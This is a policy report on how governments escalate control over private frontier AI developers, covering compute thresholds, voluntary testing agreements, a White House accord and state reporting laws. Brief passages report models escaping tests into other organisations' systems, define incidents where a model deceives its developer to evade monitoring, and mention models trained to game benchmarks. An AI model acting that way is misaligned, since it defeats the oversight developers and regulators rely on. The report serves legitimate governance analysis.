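# How governments raise control over private frontier AI developers in stages, short of public ownership

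## What staged escalation is, and where public ownership begins

Staged escalation means raising government control over a private industry in steps, each stronger than the last and each taken for a stated reason. In frontier artificial intelligence, the industry is a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Lawmakers call these frontier models and the companies frontier developers. The companies are privately owned, and their managers decide what to train, when to release it and who may use it. Governments now want a say in those decisions. They can ask for it, order it, or ultimately buy or seize the company, but most of the practical choices fall well short of that.

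### How laws pick out the frontier

What counts as "frontier" changes over time, but a law needs a test that a company can apply to itself on a given day. The usual test is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, which roughly measures the work that went into making it. The best-known American example is California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses) trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25. The law presumes that models above it pose systemic risk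 and adds obligations (*Beyond Training*, 2026).

Compute thresholds use the amount of computation spent on training as a proxy for a model's capability, based on scaling laws, the observed regularities that link more computation to better performance. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls them a simple but imprecise way to pre-select models for a closer look, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats any such threshold as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what anyone can measure. A developer can also estimate training compute before training starts, whereas tests of the finished model's capabilities have to wait until training ends. The thresholds burden few developers, since, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out, only a few companies can carry out frontier training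 runs, and only once or twice a year.

A fixed compute threshold is imprecise, though, because it is aimed at a few models but catches more every year. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), training computation at the frontier has doubled about every six months. At that pace, it takes about twenty months to grow tenfold, which is the gap between the European threshold of 10^25 operations and the Californian threshold of 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

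The compute threshold also misses some capable models. *Beyond Training* lists four ways around it, taken from the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos: a developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing ones, expand a model, or spend the extra computation when the model answers instead of when it trains. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, showed the gap in practice. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that thresholds set before these models appeared would have missed them, although they were plainly at the frontier, and concludes that the law should regulate the company rather than the model. Regulators also mostly rely on developers to report their own compute figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* looked at three jurisdictions and found that none had an independent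 technical means of checking those figures.

Most recent drafting adds a second filter, company size. SB 53 puts its heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The legislature explains in its findings that this is meant to spare smaller companies behind the frontier. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) tests both revenue and spending. A large developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months; for a very large developer the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, puts roughly five companies in the top tier. The bill was still in committee when LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) recorded its status, so these requirements are only proposals.

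The bill's upper tiers cover only developers that meet both the spending and revenue tests, so a laboratory that spends ten billion dollars on training and sells nothing stays out of them, however capable its model. The responsible official can raise the thresholds by regulation but cannot lower them. If better algorithms make a dangerous model cheap to train, Congress would have to lower the thresholds itself. In California, a state department reviews the definitions every year and sends recommendations to the legislature, which can broaden or narrow the definitions.

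### Why governments want a say

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" to cover both people's misuse of a frontier model and loss of control over it. The term means a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help from the model with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

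National security is a broader reason for state involvement. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) adds the danger that AI upsets the international balance of power and sets off military escalation. It also cites a RAND report on the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever holds them run it. RAND found that a company may be unable to protect its weights from a determined foreign state without government help. A developer might welcome state involvement for that reason.

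Another concern is private power itself. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that a technology this dangerous cannot stay in the hands of a few oligarchs. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in voting shares, with board seats and the power to block decisions. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) argues against the Sanders plan on the grounds that drawing on a shared culture does not give the public a claim to a company, and that dominance is temporary. Its example is Facebook, which once looked too central to leave in private hands, until teenagers stopped using it. Rules on testing, security and release can reduce misuse, theft and loss of control regardless of who owns the companies, but they do little about the shareholders' wealth and influence. Concentrated private power is therefore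 the one concern for which a change of ownership is itself the proposed remedy.

### Ownership and control

A company's owners hold its shares, take its profits and appoint its board. The control that matters for safety is the power to decide who gets a model, when it is released and how its developer guards it. A state can have much of this control without owning any of the company. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes how the US Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 that it needed a licence before any foreign person could have access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic switched the models off for everybody, although the government had acquired no shares in the company.

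A government can also own part of a company without controlling it. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, suggests that governments take small non-voting stakes in AI companies, which would give the public a share of the profits but no say in what the companies release.

In this report, public ownership begins when the state holds a company or a controlling share of it. A minority stake does not meet that definition. Neither does a "golden share", a special share that carries a veto over major decisions, though it may give the state more real control than a large ordinary holding. Sanders's 50 percent stake would fall almost exactly on the line. Kalash draws the line much earlier, counting subsidies, export controls, procurement and security vetoes as the start of nationalisation, which by that definition has already begun. But so wide a definition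 includes most of the defence industry and leaves no word for the moment when the owners lose their company. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* has more useful vocabulary. It distinguishes between custody of a model, authority to release it and control over access, and treats formal seizure as the outer edge of a continuum.

The Cairo Review argues that the Chinese state has less need to own shares in its AI laboratories because it already has model registration, data rules, procurement, computing allocation and party channels inside companies. It describes the assumption by many in Washington that Beijing could nationalise these laboratories overnight as partly true but mostly misleading. Beijing also has a reason to avoid a takeover, since a laboratory that loses its best researchers as a result may fall behind even with privileged access to state computing.

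The last stages of escalation differ little from public ownership. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, might allow the government to compel contracts and take up so much of the computing supply that nobody else could train a frontier model. The companies would remain privately owned but would have few decisions left to make. She adds that it is contested whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

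### Soft nationalisation

The most common name for this middle ground, soft nationalisation, comes from Cheng and Katzke's essay *Soft Nationalization* (August 2024). They were responding to the idea, popular at the time, that the US government would merge the AI laboratories into a single government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. *Soft Nationalization* defines total nationalisation as full government ownership and control, and soft nationalisation as the progressive use of many separate policy levers to increase control. The softer approach may let a government reach its main goals without full ownership.

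The essay sorts the levers into four groups. Management and governance ranges from monitoring and resident government liaisons to board seats and approval of executives. Operational control covers limits on training, customers, uses and computing power. Security and containment includes staff clearances, classified research, cybersecurity rules and a government-held off switch. Financial ownership and control starts with minority shareholdings and special taxes. The groups contain thirteen sets of levers, most of which run from mild to severe. The shareholding set ends in a complete buyout, so the list extends into public ownership.

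Cheng and Katzke predicted that the government would turn to total nationalisation only as a last resort, because policymakers would fear losing the pace that private competition brings, the parent companies are worth trillions of dollars and have integrated their AI laboratories into the rest of the business, and combinations of lighter controls would probably meet the government's security needs anyway. A reader commenting on the essay objected that a government frightened enough of superintelligence would find a way past the economic and legal obstacles. One of the authors replied that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control, and that it is unclear what ownership would add. That reply seems right for cyber weapons or exports to China, but it is weaker for the case the reader raised, in which the government thinks the technology will decide everything.

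All this was a forecast, and the paper expressly recommended none of these measures. Reporting duties, government testing before release and limits on foreign customers have since been introduced, while the largest American developers remain privately owned. The forecast about a last resort is harder to judge, because no government has yet exhausted the milder measures in a crisis.

### The steps

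The table sets out the main tools in rough order of force, with public ownership as the boundary at the bottom.

| Tool | What the government gains | What the company loses | Legal power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Early sight of models; promises about safety | Little, since it can withdraw | None |
| Reporting duty | Facts about models, risks and incidents | Some secrecy | A statute, or an existing power to demand information |
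| Supervision | Continuing examination by officials or approved verifiers | Privacy of internal files and decisions | A statute that grants access |
| Licensing | A veto before training, release or export | Freedom to act first and explain later | A licensing statute, or an older law that stretches to models |
| Emergency order | A fast, temporary halt | Use of a model, and its income, for a time | A statute that defines the emergency and limits the order |
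| Directed control | The company's main decisions | Its strategy, though owners keep their shares | Special shares, contracts or defence production powers |
| Public ownership | The company | Its private owners | A purchase, or a statute with compensation |

The ranking orders steps by how much of the decision passes from the company to the state, which is not quite the same as how much a step burdens the company. Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes fines of up to $1 million per violation per day to enforce that bill's reporting duties. A licence that an office grants in a week could easily cost a company less, even though licensing gives the state more of the decision.

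Governments also don't follow these stages in order. The Cairo Review expects the United States to move through visibility, then conditional permission, then the integration of developers into government operations, with outright nationalisation only after those fail or a crisis strikes. That sequence is sensible, but policy since 2023 has been less orderly. President Biden's executive order of that year required developers to report on their largest models, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In May 2026 several companies voluntarily agreed to let the government test models before release. On June 2 Trump signed an order on early access that disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Jenner & Block, *New AI Executive Order*). Ten days later Anthropic received the export-control letter, which in effect required a licence.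 By the end of September the administration had returned to a voluntary accord, this time with six companies (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The steps also overlap. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warns that the June order, though voluntary on its face, sets up review windows and a class of trusted partners that companies could come to feel bound by. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives already believe the government expects early access to their models. A company that is afraid to refuse has lost some control, even if no law requires it to comply.

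### Two reasons to escalate

A government may move up a step because a company has behaved badly. Two examples from SB 53 are making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk and publishing a safety framework but then ignoring it. A government may also move up a step because the technology has become more dangerous, regardless of who holds it or how well they behave.

Cheng and Katzke imagine a case in which danger alone prompts the government to take over a company. In 2035 a biotech startup develops an AI technique for modelling viruses, meant for vaccines, which also makes it easy to design pathogens of unprecedented lethality. More than a hundred laboratories could produce one if they learned of the design. Although the startup has broken no rule, the government buys it, moves its staff into a national agency, bans private research into the technique and licenses work close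 to it. The ban is needed because buying the startup would not stop the other laboratories. Quite possibly no frontier law would have covered the startup before the purchase, since a specialised virus model might not be a foundation model and a young company might not have half a billion dollars in revenue. California's legislators partly anticipated this gap, conceding in their findings that smaller developers may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need further legislation.

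The appropriate measure depends on whether the government is responding to misconduct or to danger. Misconduct calls for a measure against one company, based on evidence of what it did, which can end when the company has put things right. It also makes sense to ask whether a lighter tool, given a fair trial period, would have brought the company into line. Danger calls for a measure that applies to everyone with the same capability, based on evidence about the models. Good behaviour does not lift this restriction, which ends when there is a better defence or the fear turns out to have been exaggerated. The government may learn nothing it needs to know by waiting to see whether a company cooperates.

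In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Cairo Review interprets the dispute as a contest over who sets the limits on use. Refusing a customer's terms is not misconduct in SB 53's sense, and it does not make a model more dangerous. A government that escalates over such a refusal is seeking assured access for itself, a third aim that neither safety argument justifies.

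## Voluntary agreements: pre-release access and the White House Accord

A voluntary agreement is the lightest step because a company can refuse it, or drop it later, without breaking a law. The government asks for a safety promise or early access to a model, and in return the company gets technical help, goodwill or the hope of avoiding regulation. US officials made several such arrangements with frontier developers between August 2024 and September 2026. They cover testing by a government centre, early access to models that are good at hacking, and safety controls inside the companies.

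In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks, offers a useful standard for judging voluntary agreements. By law, any agreement CFIUS makes with a company to reduce a security risk must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Voluntary agreements are unenforceable by definition, so the more interesting questions are whether keeping the promise would reduce the danger and whether anyone outside the company could tell if it broke the promise. It is even harder to tell whether the promise changed what the company did.

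### Testing by CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's main point of contact with AI companies for testing. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic and OpenAI made testing agreements with the government in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reports. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five developers. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

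Under these agreements, a developer gives CAISI a model before release, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. The public version refuses many dangerous requests, so testing it would partly measure its refusals. Testing the model without those safeguards better shows what someone who stole it or bypassed them could do. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, the agreements allow testing in classified settings, and CAISI can continue testing after release. NIST describes the aim as sharing information and encouraging voluntary improvements, so the developer still decides whether to release the model.

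The James Madison Institute, a think tank, endorses a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that laboratories give CAISI access to models with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release. This voluntary arrangement looks good because it would give officials time to find threats and coordinate a response without a new law or a novel legal power. It is less clear what the testing has achieved. NIST's announcement includes the number of evaluations but not their results, or whether any developer delayed or changed a model because of one.

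### The June order and the unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, added a second channel for early access, centred on cybersecurity. An early draft would have made vetting mandatory, and a version that Trump declined to sign in May had a 90-day access period, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The signed order made participation voluntary and cut the period to 30 days.

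The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out the procedure. Agencies build a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can use the model to strengthen their defences before attackers get a similar one.

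Under the order, the 30 days run up to a model's release to trusted partners, although press reports usually describe them as running up to public release. The release to partners may come earlier, so the government could have access well over a month before the public. Developers cannot apply the classified threshold themselves, as they can the compute thresholds in SB 53 and the European AI Act, so they have to ask the NSA whether a model is covered. Because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, the order would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but very helpful to someone making a pathogen.

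The order's express denial of mandatory licensing conceded little, because the administration could not lawfully have imposed a permit system without an existing or new statute, as Just Security points out, and the order invoked none. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the order has no penalties for refusal, but warn that companies that refuse may lose ground in government contracting, access to federal cybersecurity resources and selection as trusted partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the government could use its role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic's export-control letter later that month made these concerns more credible.

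The order gave agencies 60 days to design the framework. An official confirmed on 3 August that it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft went to Washington to discuss it. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it.

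Most of what outsiders know about the contents therefore comes from leaks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, gathered the reports:

- The framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps to itself) that are state of the art and pose national security risks. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" had a clear definition.
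- Companies should submit a version as close to launch as possible. Officials from several agencies run the review.
- During the review the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the company's own employees face limits on using it.

If that last report is right, the framework restricts a company's internal use of an unreleased model, which most rules on release do not cover. The preference for near-final versions lets officials test something close to what customers will get, but a developer that learns of a serious fault a month before launch has less time to fix it and more reason to resist. The framework excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so it does not cover the Chinese releases that worry Washington most. American open-weight developers complain that the exclusion may lead customers to prefer closed models, which appear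 to have government approval.

It makes sense to keep the benchmark itself secret, because a developer could train a model to do well or badly on tests it had seen, and the questions might help an attacker. There is less obvious reason to hide which kinds of model are eligible or who runs the review. In its *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Trump to publish the framework. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. That matters because Britain's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models before release, by voluntary arrangement.

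No one has to disclose what happened in a review, or even that one took place, as CBS News explains in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, chose to reveal that the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". If another developer had refused to submit a model, the public might never have found out.

Critics disagree about whether the framework is too weak or too strong. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) treats the framework as voluntary in name only, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also called it de facto licensing. These complaints can both be true, because a developer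 may feel unable to refuse while the public still learns nothing about whether the model is safe.

### The White House Accord

The next agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, did not call for access to models. Trump and six executives signed it on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign the Accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed it but were not among the five developers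 with CAISI testing agreements in May.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the short text. It has four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as intended) during training and use. They concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and on preventing models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
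2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from the inside and outside auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The words about hacking are a response to failures that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed in the preceding months, in which their models escaped a test and got into other organisations' systems.

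The former CFIUS official objects mainly to the wording. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers, and a government lawyer would strike both words because nobody can show that a company has broken such a statement. This is a fair criticism of the key sentence, but the signatories also say near the end that their companies "are committed to doing this". Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and spoke of "self-policing". The text also says it may later make sense to turn the steps into law.

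The Accord originally had no dates. On 3 December, the administration's AI task force agreed some with the six companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. According to *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026), each company has until 31 December 2026 to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls, and until 31 January 2027 to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The target for the board committee is softer, as the companies "will aim" for it to meet and review compliance by 31 January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

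These dates help because having an auditor by 31 December is a definite commitment. But companies face no penalty for missing a date and have no duty to publish what the auditor finds. There is also no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so two companies could both report clean audits after very different examinations. Stan adds that auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire one on 31 December, have no findings a year later, and still have kept every dated promise about auditing. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), outside evaluators also say they are in a weak position when dealing with the companies they assess.

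None of the four layers requires a company to hold back a model that its auditor considers unsafe. However, twenty companies had earlier promised, at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recounts.

### What became of earlier promises

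The closest precedent for the Accord is a set of eight commitments that fifteen companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 and Apple made in 2024. They covered testing, information sharing, model weight security, marking AI-made content and several other subjects. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched what the companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence on each. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

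The average score was 53.3 percent and the median was 50 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 percent. Among the other companies that later signed the Accord, Anthropic scored 80 percent, Google 76.7, Meta 66.7 and Nvidia 50. xAI has no score because it had not made the 2023 commitments.

Scores for individual promises varied even more. Companies averaged 92.2 percent on marking AI-made content, but many earned those points automatically because they made no audio or image models. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on securing model weights. The paper gives two averages for that promise, 17 percent in the abstract and 22.9 percent in the results, and its scores for individual companies fit the lower one. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, based on the testing agreements they signed in 2024 with the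 body that later became CAISI. Outsiders could check this otherwise vague promise because each company had signed a specific agreement with a named agency.

These figures measure disclosure, so actual compliance could be higher or lower. A company that guarded its weights well but kept quiet about it would score zero, although some silence about security is reasonable. Some of the other scoring was generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study also does not show what the commitments caused. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, received the six highest scores, and they might well have done much of this work without being asked.

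After the 2024 election, FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* asked all sixteen companies whether they would keep their commitments. Only some explicitly said yes, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Nobody formally cancelled the commitments, even after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but it is not obvious who would still have held a company to them.

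The Seoul commitments are a clearer test because one of them was to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how the company will manage severe risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that eight of the twenty signatories had not done so by the time it appeared in November 2025. Because publishing a document is easy to do and easy to check, this 40 percent failure rate is a bad sign for harder commitments.

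The published frameworks also scored poorly when Stelling, Murray and colleagues rated twelve of them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), using 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers think low scores may be natural in so young a field. It is more worrying that many commitments were too vague for a reader to tell whether the company had kept them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a broader review, rates the laboratories' voluntary commitments as failing on four of six dimensions of governance and strained on the other two. These ratings are based on documents rather than observed conduct. They reflect the fact that developers write the commitments, choose the tests, revise the terms on their own and have no forum in which they must justify a safety decision. A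 board committee under the Accord would supply part of that forum, but inside the company.

### The case for and against voluntary terms

The best argument for voluntary terms is speed. The administration went from an executive order to a working framework in two months, and from the Accord to dated milestones in just over two months. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, is in committee. Voluntary terms are also easy to revise, which matters when the tests are poor. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex. A statute that prescribed today's methods could make them hard to replace.

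Another advantage of voluntary agreements is access to expertise. The people who know most about a frontier model usually work for its developer, and they will probably explain more to a partner than to an inspector who can fine them. Wang and colleagues accept that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and pursue aims other than reducing their legal risk. The James Madison Institute also makes a political argument, predicting that a regulatory choke point built with good intentions will become a tool of political power for a later administration.

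Much of this flexibility is just as useful to a company that wants to do less. A developer that can revise its promises alone can weaken them when a rival catches up, which gives the rival a reason to do the same. Wang and colleagues also warn that a public pledge can make a company appear to be taking serious action when it has changed nothing. And a voluntary agreement binds only the developers that choose to join, and the ones that most need watching may not.

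On the day Trump signed the June order, OpenAI called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models by CAISI and for independent audits, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The Decoder suspects that commercial interest played a part, since large companies can afford compulsory reviews more easily than small ones. Even so, a request from one of the industry's leaders makes it difficult to argue that binding tests would be unworkable for the industry.

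The evidence so far suggests that voluntary agreements are a good way to get models to government testers quickly. There is much less evidence that they restrain a company when restraint would mean giving up a launch or a lead over competitors.

### What outsiders could check by February 2027

The December dates mean that part of the Accord can be tested soon. The table suggests a reasonable standard for each promise. Its dates come from the White House statement, but the companies have not agreed to the evidence or the tests of failure.

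| Promise | Due | Evidence to look for | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety team | 31 December 2026 | The name of its head and a description of its powers | No team, or a team that cannot get problems fixed |
| Outside auditor | 31 December 2026 | The auditor's name and the scope of the work | No auditor, or one without access to the controls |
| Roadmap for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | A public document with a timeline | No announcement, or a roadmap without dates |
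| Minimum internal standards | 31 January 2027 | The standards, or a summary precise enough to show a breach | No standards, or only general principles |
| Board committee review | Aim of 31 January 2027 | The committee's members and the date it met | No meeting and no new date |
| Completed outside audit | None | A report or summary from the auditor | Nothing, because no deadline exists |

The roadmap is the only commitment that requires a public announcement, so a company that has not published one by 1 January has broken its promise. A company could keep its other commitments without telling anyone, so without public evidence they should be recorded as "unverified", which is also what a zero often meant in the study by Wang and colleagues. But if most of the six companies have not even named an auditor by the end of February, the Accord will have failed to provide public assurance, whatever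 the companies have done in private.

The government could settle many of these questions itself by publishing a one-page list of the promises each company has met. The list could go in the new AI task force's report on the technology's risks and opportunities, which is due within 120 days of the task force's creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That deadline falls on about 1 February, the day after the last of the agreed dates.

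## Reporting duties: what developers must disclose, and when

A reporting duty leaves every decision about a model with its developer but requires the developer to disclose certain facts truthfully. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws imposing such duties on frontier developers, the European Union has its own version, and the proposed FRONTIER Act would replace the state laws with a federal one.

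The California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) after finding that the major developers already published safety frameworks by choice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. SB 53 also gives those frameworks legal force, because the state's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to follow its own. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence for later regulation. Officials who want to escalate to a stronger power will need evidence to justify it.

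President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to make companies report training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in 2025. A president can end such a duty alone, while ending a state statute takes a vote of the state's legislature, a court ruling or a federal law that overrides it.

California's and New York's laws are weaker versions of earlier bills. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts that California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's original RAISE Act would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before release and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's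 AI safety and transparency bill*. The final version has much lower fines and wording closer to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, largely follows the other two but also requires outside audits, which Wilson Sonsini (2026) says no state AI law had done before.

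### Who has to report

New York and Illinois copied SB 53's two tests, training compute and revenue. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about its models and report serious incidents. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments.

Under the three statutes, only large developers can be fined for failing to report. A start-up with $400 million in revenue that trains a frontier model must report an incident, but faces no fine if it doesn't. The FRONTIER Act makes any frontier developer liable for failing to report.

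The federal bill also uses AI spending to sort companies into tiers. A laboratory with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years would be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act but not under SB 53. The reverse is true of a company with $600 million in annual revenue and only $500 million in AI spending. Spending is probably the better test because it tracks the scale of what a company can train more closely than revenue does. The bill's top tier mainly adds ongoing assessment by an independent verifier.

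The European Commission can use criteria in an annex to the AI Act to designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the Act's compute threshold, according to a Commission document posted by PPC Land (2025). The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act give no official that power.

### What developers have to disclose

SB 53 lists ten topics that a large developer's safety framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the safeguards that then apply, the security of unreleased model weights and the use of outside assessors. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

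SB 53 makes developers explain in a framework whether and how they manage catastrophic risk, but it prescribes no particular standards, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Since a large developer can be fined for breaking its framework, it has a reason to write one that is easy to comply with. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is slightly more demanding because it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. The FRONTIER Act goes further, giving a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to set minimum requirements.

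**Model reports.** A developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model. If the report comes out on release day, officials have no time to object before the release. Smaller frontier developers must report basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make models easier to compare.

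**Incidents.** The three states define a "critical safety incident" in nearly identical words. It is any of these:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to produce it does not count.

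Under the first of these definitions, if a foreign state stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt. This is a serious flaw because officials can do much more about stolen weights before anyone has used them. The bill in the US House drops the injury requirement for both stolen weights and loss of control.

**Internal use.** A company may use a new model for its own research and coding long before it releases the model, if it ever does. A duty to report at release misses that period. All three states therefore require large developers to send officials a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The word "any" weakens this duty because a company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise, although it must explain in its framework how it assesses these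 risks.

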